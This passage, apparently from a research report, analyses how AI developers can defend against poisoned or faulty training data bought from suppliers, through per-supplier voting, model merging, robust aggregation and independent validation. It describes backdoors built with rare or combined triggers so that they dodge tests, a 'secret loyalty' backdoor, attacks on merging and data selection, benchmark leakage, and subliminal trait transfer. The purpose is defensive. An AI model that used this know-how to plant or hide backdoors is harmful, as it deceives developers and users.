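Their method has two problems when applied to a language model. First, it has to search all candidate models to compare two datasets, which is impractical, and the proof ignores how much computation this takes. Second, it measures average error on ordinary inputs. A supplier that plants a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes that average, so the method could accept that supplier's data for training. The theory is therefore reassuring about widespread mistakes and sabotage, but a vote also protects against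 backdoors.

### When honest suppliers differ

In Qiao and Valiant's result, differences between honest sources set a minimum error. If η, which measures those differences, is 0.05, no method can guarantee an error below 0.10, no matter how much data it has. The error of a faster method in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) still includes a term for these differences. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that honest sources don't differ. They cite earlier work which found that when sources provide different kinds of input but label them by the same rule, one can reliably learn a separate model for each source, but not a single model for all of them.

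Suppose eight vendors write everyday English conversations and a ninth writes legal advice in Swahili. An outlier-detection method may reject the ninth vendor's data even though it is legitimate. If a separate model is trained on each vendor's data and the models vote, the other eight may outvote the ninth on questions that only it can answer.

Differences in how honest suppliers interpret instructions also make a vote easier to attack. If four of nine labelling firms think "photos of cats" excludes cats in the background, the honest vote on such a photo is 5–4, and an attacker who compromises one of the five can flip it.

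To get the full benefit, a developer should order the same mix of work from every supplier, with the same instructions. If it hires Surge for preference comparisons and Handshake for academic experts, it can't combine their results by voting, because the two suppliers are doing different work. However, a mistake in the shared instructions would affect all the suppliers at once.

Matching orders can strengthen a backdoor in pooled data, as the German-language experiment showed. Training a separate model on each supplier's data should prevent this, because no model trains on both the poisoned examples and another supplier's clean ones.

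### Keeping only what many sources agree on

A developer can also check whether sources agree before training on their data. For data copied from the web, the NSA guidance recommends "consensus-based approaches" because it describes deciding which domains to trust as ad hoc and insufficient. Its example is to accept a photo and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites. It also recommends combining the outputs of several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them.

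Filtering by consensus takes much less compute than a vote between models, because it produces one training set and one model. But it discards anything that appears in only one place, such as a specialist's original article. It also counts copies as independent support, so a false caption that 50 sites took from the same source looks well supported.

Websites are also cheap to acquire. Some public datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change its content. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost as little as $60. A rule requiring agreement between three domains would therefore stop few determined attackers. Requiring more domains, or trying to count separate owners, would be safer but would discard more good data.

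Consensus works better for labels that a developer orders itself. The developer can have three firms label every photo and keep the majority label, so that no single firm can change a label when the other two agree. This costs three times as much per photo. Consensus is harder to apply to long expert answers, because two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common.

### Voting with language models

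Voting is difficult with language models for the same reason. Two models trained on clean data rarely write identical replies, so a vote on whole replies would often have no clear winner. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time. Each model proposes the next token, the most popular one is added to the reply, and all the models continue from there. The guarantee for the whole reply is only as strong as the guarantee for the token whose vote is easiest to overturn.

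Preventing a particular harmful change to a reply is often easier than preventing any change at all. Suppose nine models, each trained on a different supplier's data, vote on an agent's next action, with seven votes for "save draft", two for "send email" and none for "transfer money". Three compromised suppliers could change the result to "send email". Changing it to "transfer money" would take four, because three would still leave "save draft" ahead by four votes to three.

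Ghitu and Wicker tested this on 50,000 examples of agents choosing between 150 tools. They divided the examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool.

The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. Models trained on just 100 examples each can therefore be useful together, but this comparison doesn't measure how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but still require 500 times the computation, or nine times with nine suppliers.

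The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary chat. The researchers divided preference comparisons into 20 parts and used them to train models of one to four billion parameters. Against an attacker who alters one comparison, they could guarantee the first token of the reply for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. Against nine altered comparisons, this fell to 10% to 46%. A newer voting rule, which adds a run-off between the leading candidates, raised the figure for nine alterations to 42% to 62%. Even with one altered comparison, the guaranteed part of a reply averaged only six to eight tokens.

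Real attacks may do far less damage than these worst-case figures allow. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the most vulnerable model, the attack worked 48.9% of the time when they trained one model on all the data, and 5.7% when 20 models voted. The poisoned comparisons came from across the dataset, so most or all of the 20 models probably saw some. The vote may have helped because each model saw only about a twentieth as many. If all the poison came from one supplier, splitting the data by supplier should work even better, although the experiment didn't test that.

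In each of these experiments, the models that voted together were copies of a single pretrained model. If that model contained a backdoor, every copy would inherit it, and they could all vote for the attacker's chosen output. Training nine language models from scratch would avoid this, but each would learn from only a fraction of the text. Web text also has millions of suppliers, so it doesn't divide naturally into nine parts. For now, voting is more practical for the data that developers buy for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

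### Combining suppliers' influence during training

A developer can limit each supplier's influence while training a single model, which avoids running several. At each training step, each example produces a gradient, a small adjustment to the model's parameters. The program normally averages these gradients, so one extreme gradient can change the model a lot. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that is harder to distort, such as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

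Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved that this can fail in large models when it treats each example separately. The proof covers linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks, and two kinds of robust aggregation. It shows that attackers can make training settle on almost any model they choose once the number of parameters reaches about

169 × (H/P)²

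where H is the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, this is about 1.7 million parameters.

A model with many parameters can change in many directions. The gradient from a single honest example points mostly in an irrelevant direction, and only the sum of many gradients points in the right one. Attackers can make the gradients from all their examples point the same way, so each poisoned example has far more effect than an honest one.

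Hoang suggests "source-based learning" as an improvement. The program first averages the gradients within each supplier's data, then combines the suppliers' averages robustly. A supplier can't gain influence by sending more data, and each honest supplier's average is a better guide than the gradient from a single example.

Hoang estimates that the dangerous model size is then proportional to N × (H/P)², where H is now the number of honest suppliers, P is the number of malicious ones, and N is the number of examples each honest supplier provides. With eight honest suppliers, one malicious one and a million examples from each, this comes to about 64 million parameters, multiplied by an unknown constant factor. Many language models have billions of parameters. But the estimate is an unproved conjecture about simple models, and Hoang expects neural networks to withstand attacks at larger sizes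 than the formula suggests. Differences between honest suppliers would again help the attacker.

### Averaging fine-tuned models

Model merging is much simpler. The developer makes nine copies of one pretrained model, fine-tunes each on a different supplier's data, and averages their parameters into a single model. This model takes no more compute to run than any one of the nine.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, found that merging models can remove much of a backdoor's effect. They fine-tuned five copies of BERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and planted a different backdoor in each by poisoning 20% of its training data. Before merging, the backdoors' triggers made the models give the attacker's answer between 81.5% and 100% of the time. After all five were merged, the rate was 4% for the most weakened backdoor and 48.6%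 for the least weakened.

Even the higher figure overstates the attack's success, because a clean model also gave the attacker's answer on 41.4% of the same reviews by mistake. The merged model was still about 93% accurate on ordinary reviews. Across all the experiments, which included larger models, merging cut the success of attacks by about 75% on average.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) may explain this: when two models start from the same pretrained model, averaging their parameters produces internal signals close to the average of the two models' signals. If one model in nine has a backdoor, averaging all nine may leave only about a ninth of the backdoor's effect. But averaging has no guarantee like the one for voting, and a strong enough backdoor could survive.

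Merging models from nine suppliers would also be a harder test than the film reviews, because each model would have seen different examples. Arora and colleagues' five models had all learned the same task from the same dataset, apart from the poison. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites several studies in which merging separately fine-tuned models improved performance on a shared task, which gives some reason for optimism. The five backdoors in Arora and colleagues' test were also all different. An attacker who had broken into several suppliers could plant the same backdoor in each, and averaging would then dilute it much less.

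Attackers can also target merging itself. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) studies such attacks on language models and cites earlier successful attacks on image models. The usual worry is that a developer will download finished models from strangers and merge them. A data supplier has less control because the developer does the fine-tuning, so the supplier can influence the parameters only through its examples. That should make it harder to design a backdoor that survives the averaging.

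A developer could use the merged model for ordinary conversation and the nine separate models only when an agent is about to take a serious action, such as transferring money. There are few enough possible actions for a vote to work well, and paying for nine models is easier to justify when they run only occasionally.

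## Taking validation data from a different supplier

A developer can train one model in the usual way and test it on data from a supplier that provided none of its training data. This is much cheaper than training nine models so that the good ones can outvote a bad one. If vendor A labels some cats wrongly in the training photos, the model will learn the mistake, and correctly labelled photos from vendor B should expose it.

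The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. A supplier can corrupt only the data it delivers, so A can't tamper with B's photos.
2. Faults in the training data show up when the developer tests the model on clean validation data.
3. A and B are not compromised together.
4. The developer can act on a warning, for example by finding the bad data and retraining without it.

Each of these premises can be false. A backdoor may leave the score on B's photos unchanged, one subcontractor may work for both vendors, and a developer may see a poor score without knowing which data caused it. Even if A can't tamper with the test, A may be able to find out what is in it, which can be nearly as useful to A as tampering.

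### Why holding back some of the same data is not enough

Developers usually get validation data from a random split, shuffling all their data and holding back, say, a tenth. This detects memorisation but not a consistent mistake by the supplier, because the held-back tenth contains the same mistake.

Suppose a fifth of supplier A's photos have a cat in the background, and A labels all of these "no cat". A model that learns A's rule perfectly will score 100% on photos held back from A's delivery, but 80% on a similar mix of photos that supplier B has labelled correctly.

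Random mistakes are easier to notice. If A's workers get 10% of the labels wrong at random, no model can predict which ones, so even a perfect cat detector would score only 90% on A's held-back photos. The developer would see that something was wrong even without data from B.

Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese article on the data trade, describes a fraud that a random split could easily miss. A leading Chinese AI company ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming answers at 50 yuan each. After layers of subcontractors took their cut, the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per answer. Because buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery, the contractors polished the first 5% and generated the rest with scripts. If a developer held back a random tenth of such a delivery for validation, about 95% of those answers would be scripted too, and a model that imitated the scripts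 would score well.

### What a single supplier can hide

A supplier that fills both orders can also pass on near-duplicates. For example, an accountant writes an exercise about a late invoice, then makes nine more by changing the company names and amounts. If seven of the ten go into the training set and three into the validation set, the validation exercises are nearly the same as ones the model was trained on. A search for exact copies won't find them. Such variations take little work to make. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), another article published on Huxiu, AI companies themselves may turn 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000 by changing their form.

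Hiding deliberate contamination takes little skill when one supplier controls both the training and validation data. An attacker who wants a model to miss grey cats can label them "no cat" in the training photos, then either do the same in the validation photos or leave grey cats out of them.

Even honest experts can hide a problem if they both write the training answers and judge the results, because they may prefer answers that resemble their own. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated this by using the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the experts at two imaginary data companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' replies to 805 new requests.

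GPT-4o rated the two copies about equally. It chose the one trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and its verdicts put that copy 7 Elo points ahead. Claude chose the one trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time, and its verdicts put that copy 81 points ahead.

Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same 93-verdict difference between the judges, so the experiment can't show whether one judge was biased or both were. It also used AI models instead of people. But it shows that the choice of judge can change which model looks better, even when nobody cheats and no test question leaks.

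### How much risk separate validation removes

Contamination goes undetected if the training supplier is compromised and the developer gets no warning. The chance that the training supplier is compromised is p. To get a warning, the developer needs a clean validation supplier, which has probability 1 − p, and validation data that reveals the fault, which has probability d, the detection rate. If the two suppliers are compromised independently, the chance of undetected contamination is therefore

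p[1 − (1 − p)d]

The formula assumes that a compromised validation supplier always hides the fault. This is pessimistic, because an unrelated mistake by B would often leave A's mistake visible.

| Arrangement, with p = 5% | Chance of undetected contamination |
|---|---|
| One supplier for both sets, which hides everything | 5% |
| Separate suppliers, d = 10% | 4.5% |
| Separate suppliers, d = 50% | 2.6% |
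| Separate suppliers, d = 90% | 0.73% |
| Separate suppliers, d = 100% | 0.25% |

Separate validation makes undetected contamination about seven times less likely if the detection rate is 90%, but it hardly helps if the rate is 10%. Even perfect detection leaves a risk of p², or 0.25%, because both suppliers may be compromised.

The benefit of a separate supplier also depends on how often the first supplier's own validation data would reveal its faults. If it would reveal them 80% of the time, as it might with random mistakes, the risk is already down to 1%, and a separate supplier with a 90% detection rate would reduce it only to 0.73%. The benefit is greatest for consistent mistakes and deliberate attacks, which the first supplier's own data is less likely to reveal.

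Adding a second validation supplier has a limited benefit because it protects against a compromised validation supplier, but not against faults that neither test covers. Suppose a developer investigates if either validation set gives a poor score, and clean data from both suppliers would miss the same 10% of faults. The second supplier then reduces the risk from 0.73% to 0.51%. With only one validation supplier, raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would reduce the risk slightly more, to 0.49%.

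Separate validation can also catch some of the problems that pooling makes more common. With five equal training suppliers, validation data from a sixth, and a 90% detection rate, the chance of undetected contamination is about 3.3%, compared with 22.6% with no detection. The detection rate would probably be lower in practice, because a fault in a fifth of the data tends to lower the score less than a fault in all of it.

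### Keeping the test away from the training supplier

The first premise, that a supplier can corrupt only what it delivers, can fail even when access controls stop vendor A from editing vendor B's files. If A learns B's validation questions, it can put them in the training data, and the model will score well because it has memorised the answers.

Public tests don't protect against this, because any supplier can read them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal check of GPT-4 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones.

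Private tests can leak too, because an outside firm testing a commercial model over the internet has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. For this reason, data vendor Scale AI normally includes a model in its private rankings only if its developer has never had a model tested on the same questions, according to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). Scale AI makes occasional exceptions for major launches and marks those results in grey.

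The developer's staff may also pass information to the training supplier, perhaps just by sending sample questions to explain what they want. Huxiu reports that news of what Chinese AI companies plan to buy circulates first among purchasing managers and suppliers they know. A supplier with a contact inside can start recruiting experts and sending samples two weeks before its rivals.

Sometimes the developer asks for data that resembles the test. According to AI CERTs, which cites a 2025 Business Insider report, contractors on a Scale AI platform allegedly wrote prompts that mirrored the tasks in WebDev Arena, a public coding ranking, to improve the ranking of xAI's Grok 3 model. The chief executive of LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. Training on such prompts means the test is no longer independent of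 the training data, even if nobody has broken into anything.

A leak of the grading rules can be as bad as a leak of the questions. Another model often grades long answers using the experts' criteria. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Scale AI researcher He Yunzhong compares this model to a teaching assistant who marks exams with a professor's notes and doesn't need to be especially clever. For example, the criteria for a legal answer might award points for naming the relevant law, stating the deadline and recommending a lawyer. A supplier that knows this can write training answers that do all three and still give bad advice. The grading model may miss the bad advice because the criteria don't include a check for it.

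A supplier can also learn from the scores that a developer sends back. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) considers a developer that receives more data than it needs and uses a program to select the best examples. An attacker can imitate the style of highly ranked examples, write several poisoned versions of each one, score them with the selection program or a good copy, and submit the highest-scoring version. The attacker can't change the program, the evaluation or the developer's clean data, so the first premise still appears to hold. If 1% of the delivered examples are poisoned but 3% of the selected ones are, the program has tripled the proportion of poisoned examples.

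A supplier might use the same approach against validation. If it gets a detailed score for every trial batch, it could keep adjusting its data until the damage no longer showed. A developer can make this harder by telling suppliers only whether a batch passed, and by never using some of the validation questions on trial batches.

### What hospitals have learned

Medical researchers have long tested models on patients from hospitals that provided none of the training data, a practice they call external validation. In a well-known 2018 example, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. The model ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93.1% of the time on unseen X-rays from the same two systems, but 81.5% of the time on X-rays from Indiana University.

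Part of the problem was that the researchers could train a model to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking for pneumonia, would have scored 86.1% on the combined data. A model that uses this shortcut also scores well on a randomly split test set, because that set contains X-rays from both sources in the same proportions as the training set. The shortcut doesn't help on X-rays from a third hospital system.

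Later studies found similar drops. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. On the same measure it scored 63%, while its developer, Epic, had reported 76% to 83%. In 2022, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 models for reading medical scans. On data from elsewhere, 81% of the models did worse than on data from their original source, 49% did worse by at least 5 percentage points, and 24% by at least 10.

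These results support the second premise, that faults in training data show up on data from another source, at least when a model has learned something peculiar to one source. They also suggest that testing on another source can raise false alarms. Hospitals have different patients, scanners and ways of recording a diagnosis, so a model can do worse at a second hospital even if the first one's data was accurate. A developer that treated every drop of 5 points as a sign of contamination would have suspected about half of the models in the review.

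A developer can prevent some false alarms by giving both suppliers the same instructions and having each label the same few hundred photos. If the suppliers disagree about how to label cats in the background, the developer will know before training. A dishonest supplier that recognises the shared photos can still pass this check by labelling them carefully.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. One is that training and test data should be "appropriately independent of one another", and that developers should consider patients, sites and data collection methods as possible sources of dependence. The principle doesn't require a different supplier, but it would be hard to argue that two datasets from one hospital are independent of site.

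### Using trusted data to guide training

Clean data from a separate source can help during training as well as afterwards. A developer can use a trusted reference set, a small dataset it has strong reason to think is clean, to decide which suppliers' data should have more influence on the model. The methods in the previous section mostly need a majority of suppliers to be honest, but with a trusted reference set, a developer may be able to get a good model even if most suppliers are bad.

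Konstantinov and Lampert proposed one such method in 2019. It measures each supplier's distance from the reference set in the same way that Konstantinov and colleagues later compared suppliers with each other. It then gives each supplier a weight, choosing the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here αᵢ is supplier i's weight, dᵢ is its distance from the reference set and mᵢ is the number of examples it provides. The weights add up to 1, and the developer chooses λ. The first part of the formula favours suppliers whose data resembles the reference set. The second favours using plenty of data, because a model trained on few examples is more likely to be wrong by chance.

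Suppose two suppliers each provide 10,000 examples, their distances are 0.02 and 0.30, and λ is 1. Equal weights give a total of about 0.167, while putting all the weight on the closer supplier gives 0.03, so the method uses only that supplier. If the distances were 0.02 and 0.021, equal weights would give about 0.028, which is less than 0.03, so the method would use both.

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published in 2021, does something similar at every training step. They designed it for federated learning, but a developer could treat each supplier as one of the participants that send model changes to the central server. The server works as follows:

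1. It calculates its own change to the model from a small trusted dataset of about 100 examples.
2. It compares the direction of each participant's change with the direction of its own. A change in the same direction gets a trust score of 1, one at a 60-degree angle gets 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets 0.
3. It scales all the changes to the same size as its own, so nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
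4. It averages the changes, using the trust scores as weights.

Both methods favour data that resembles the reference set. A supplier of unusual but correct data may lose influence, while a supplier that plants a rare backdoor in otherwise normal data may keep most of its influence. The developer also needs different validation data for the final test, because training has already adapted the model to the reference set.

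This approach depends on the reference set being clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that start from a small set of supposedly clean examples. Most of these defences catch poisoned data or repair a poisoned model. The researchers put some bad examples into the set to see how the defences would be affected.

| Defence | Bad examples in the "clean" set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
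|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD (finds poisoned models) | 10 of 1,000 | Ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
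| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Accuracy on clean test data | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

A single bad image made the first defence perform worse than guessing. I-BAU removes a backdoor by putting triggers on some clean images and retraining the model to ignore the triggers. Eight poisoned images were enough to undo most of the removal. MW-Net was much more robust, and still did better than no defence when a fifth of its reference labels were wrong.

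Errors in validation data affect an ordinary accuracy score less than they affect most of these defences. If 1 of 100 validation labels is wrong, the score changes by at most one percentage point. Using the same 100 examples to detect poisoned data or repair a model is riskier, so a developer should check examples used for those purposes more thoroughly than examples used only for scoring.

Checking by hand has limits. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they still missed many. When the attacker had slightly changed the image but not the label, people did about as badly as random selection and worse than most automated methods.

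A developer without a trustworthy second supplier can instead try to select clean examples from data it doesn't trust. Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned examples tend to follow different patterns from clean ones, so the split tends to separate them. Across a wide range of attacks, every example the method selected was clean. This is promising for images, but the method relies on poisoned examples being statistically different from the rest. A labelling firm that consistently misunderstands its instructions may produce data with no such split.

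### What a bad validation supplier can do

Adding a validation supplier means trusting one more company. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of two is compromised is 9.75%. Separate validation makes a developer less likely to release a damaged model unknowingly, but more likely to have to deal with some bad data.

A compromised validation supplier can't plant anything in the model if the developer uses the data only for scoring, but it can influence which version of the model the developer keeps. *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates fake validation examples to make an inferior version look best, without changing the training data.

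For a model that reads handwritten digits, replacing the whole validation set led the developer to choose a version whose loss, a measure of error, was 21 times that of the version they should have picked. When the researchers tried to get a slow version chosen instead, the chosen version took 3.8 times as long to run. These results were the same when the attacker knew only which designs the developer was considering, not the finished models. Replacing only part of the validation set could also work.

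The attack was much less effective on other tasks. For small photos of objects, the loss rose by only 12% to 18%, and attempts to make the developer choose a slower model either had no effect or led to a faster one. For spoken commands, the loss was two to four times as high, but the attack on speed again led to a faster model. The attacker can only choose among versions that the developer has trained, so the attack does little harm if all of them are good.

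A bad validation supplier can also cause false alarms. Huxiu reports that large Chinese developers now measure whether each supplier's data improves a model and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. A validation supplier that also sells training data would have a motive to write questions that make a competitor's data look useless.

Validation data can be bad by accident, too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that AI companies have often used to compare models. According to 硅星人, OpenAI stopped using it, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. A model may fail a faulty problem even if its code is good.

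### Companies that sell both training data and tests

Several large data sellers also publish tests that rank models. Scale AI launched its SEAL rankings in 2024, covering coding, mathematics, instruction following and multilingual ability. In 2025 it added SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

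Mercor publishes a family of tests covering law, investment banking, consulting, accounting, medicine and software. Its experts and industry partners write all the tasks, according to its *APEX Benchmarks*. 硅星人 reports that Mercor has also set up a research department that works on evaluation, data and post-training. In China, UniPat, a data company less than a year old, has published a test with 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases and about 22 grading criteria for each.

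Bansal and Maini worry that a firm that sells a developer its training data will design tests that suit that developer's models. Huxiu describes data companies with the opposite incentive, which publish tests that nearly every model fails and then sell developers similar data to raise their scores. Some of these tests reject correct solutions because the grading program accepts only one method. Others use ambiguous questions or combine unrelated tasks to make failure more likely. Huxiu doesn't name most of the firms, so it is hard to know how common this is.

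The rankings themselves are inconclusive. In one recent version of Mercor's ranking for agents, Anthropic had four of the top five models and Google had the other. Both companies are Mercor customers, but so is OpenAI, which had none. Bansal and Maini likewise say they don't see signs in Scale's SEAL rankings of the bias they simulated.

People in the industry give reasons for combining the two businesses. One told TMTPost that data which improves an ability is bound to have something in common with a test of that ability, but that a company producing large amounts of data almost identical to a test is only raising scores. He said the right balance is hard to find. Sun Yiyou, who helped build a rival test at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the same interview that preparing a model for a good test is useful, because a model that learns to do realistic professional tasks gets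 better at the work itself. This is a good argument for using tests to decide what data to buy, but a developer that does so needs a separate test from someone else to find out whether the data worked.

Scale AI says its private questions can't be gamed, and in 2024 it planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work. Truong and colleagues still list the outside review as planned and rate trust in the rankings as moderate. They propose keeping test questions secret but publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it works.

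Questions about Scale's independence grew in June 2025, when Meta, one of its customers, bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta would get no preferential access, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, wrote that Scale keeps each customer's data separate and that directors withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

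These safeguards are mainly meant to stop one customer from seeing another's secrets. They would also make it harder for validation questions to leak into training data, if Scale applies the same separation between its own departments. They wouldn't help if the same experts write a customer's training answers and then judge its models, or if the training and validation groups follow the same mistaken instructions. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and, more fundamentally, that different organisations do the training work and the testing.

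The US government's tests of face recognition software are similar to validating on data from a different supplier. NIST runs the tests and sells no training data to the companies taking part. It withholds the test images from them, often even after the test is over, and publishes the results.

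## Contamination that clean validation data does not reveal

A test can reveal only the faults that its questions trigger, even if the questions are secret, the answers are correct and the supplier is honest. Almost any test will detect a general loss of accuracy, but most will miss a backdoor like the yellow square in the cat photos.

### Broad loss of accuracy

According to Banerjee and Aarne, sabotage that makes a model generally less capable is fairly easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. The difficulty depends on how much performance drops and how many test questions are used.

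Suppose a developer's old model got 90% of 1,000 validation questions right, and its new model gets 88% of a fresh 1,000. Some of the difference may be luck, because one set may happen to be harder. The standard error measures how much such a difference typically varies by luck. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each set has n questions, it is

√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n + a₂(1 − a₂)/n)

For 1,000 questions this is about 1.4 percentage points, so the two-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a drop at least that large about 8% of the time. With 10,000 questions in each set, the same drop is about 4.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

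Giving both models the same questions takes less work than writing more questions. Suppose that out of 1,000 shared questions, the new model fails 30 that the old one got right and passes 10 that the old one got wrong. The two-point drop is then about 3.2 standard errors, more than it would be with separate question sets, because neither model had an easier set.

None of this helps if the new model has also improved for other reasons. A better training method that adds three points would hide a two-point loss from bad data.

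### Faults in one subject, and slight biases

A serious fault confined to a small subject barely changes the overall validation score. If 100 of 10,000 validation questions are about tax, and contaminated data cuts the model's accuracy on them from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points. That is less than one standard error, while the drop on the tax questions alone is nearly seven standard errors.

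A developer should therefore check the score for each subject separately. This produces some false alarms, because with 100 subjects and a threshold of two standard errors, about two would look worse by chance. The check also requires a validation supplier that covers the subject.

A bias may not affect accuracy, because many questions have no single right answer. For example, a contaminated model might recommend one company's accounting software 55% of the time, when a clean model would recommend it 50% of the time. The developer would have to ask each model roughly 1,800 suitable questions for that difference to reach three standard errors.

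Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias relatively easy to find, because evaluators can ask about sensitive subjects repeatedly and the bias will keep appearing. They add that people disagree about what a neutral answer is. A developer may clearly measure a difference between two models and still not know which is biased.

### Backdoors

The rarer a backdoor's trigger is, the less likely it is to be in the validation questions. Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt per million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 validation prompts contains it is

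1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The developer would need to test about three million prompts for a 95% chance that the trigger appears at least once. Even then, a few triggered failures would be hard to notice among the hundreds of thousands of other errors a 90% accurate model would make. After release, a model that handles ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

A backdoor trigger can be very rare without looking strange. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need several triggers at once, so that they do not activate during the developer's tests. If two unrelated features each appear in one prompt in 1,000, both appear in about one prompt in a million.

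Taking validation data from a different supplier doesn't help detect a backdoor, because an honest supplier doesn't know the trigger and has no reason to include it. Data held back from the compromised supplier's own delivery might include the trigger, but the attacker's answers would be marked as correct, so the backdoor would raise the model's score. If separate validation detects 1% of such contamination, it reduces a 5% risk of undetected contamination only to about 4.95%.

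Badly made backdoors are easier to notice because they sometimes activate without the trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to declare its love for a politician after an odd sentence about a sunset. After about 1,000 training examples, the model also did this on 21% of inputs without the sentence, and after 16,000 examples, on 1%. Even at 1%, 10,000 validation prompts would produce about 100 bizarre replies, but the developer would have to read the replies as well as score them to notice.

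### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The experiment with German and lists of numbers, described earlier, relied on the same effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design:

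1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a particular animal, such as cats.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

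The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals in Alibaba's Qwen. Nief and colleagues tried other animals and settings with Qwen. Under the model's default standing instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing told the model that it was ChatGPT. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

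Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student being made from the same base model. For example, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. In Blank and colleagues' explanation, telling the teacher to love owls shifts its internal signals in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student made from the same base model can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, and the love of owls comes with it. In a different model, the numbers don't correspond to the same shift.

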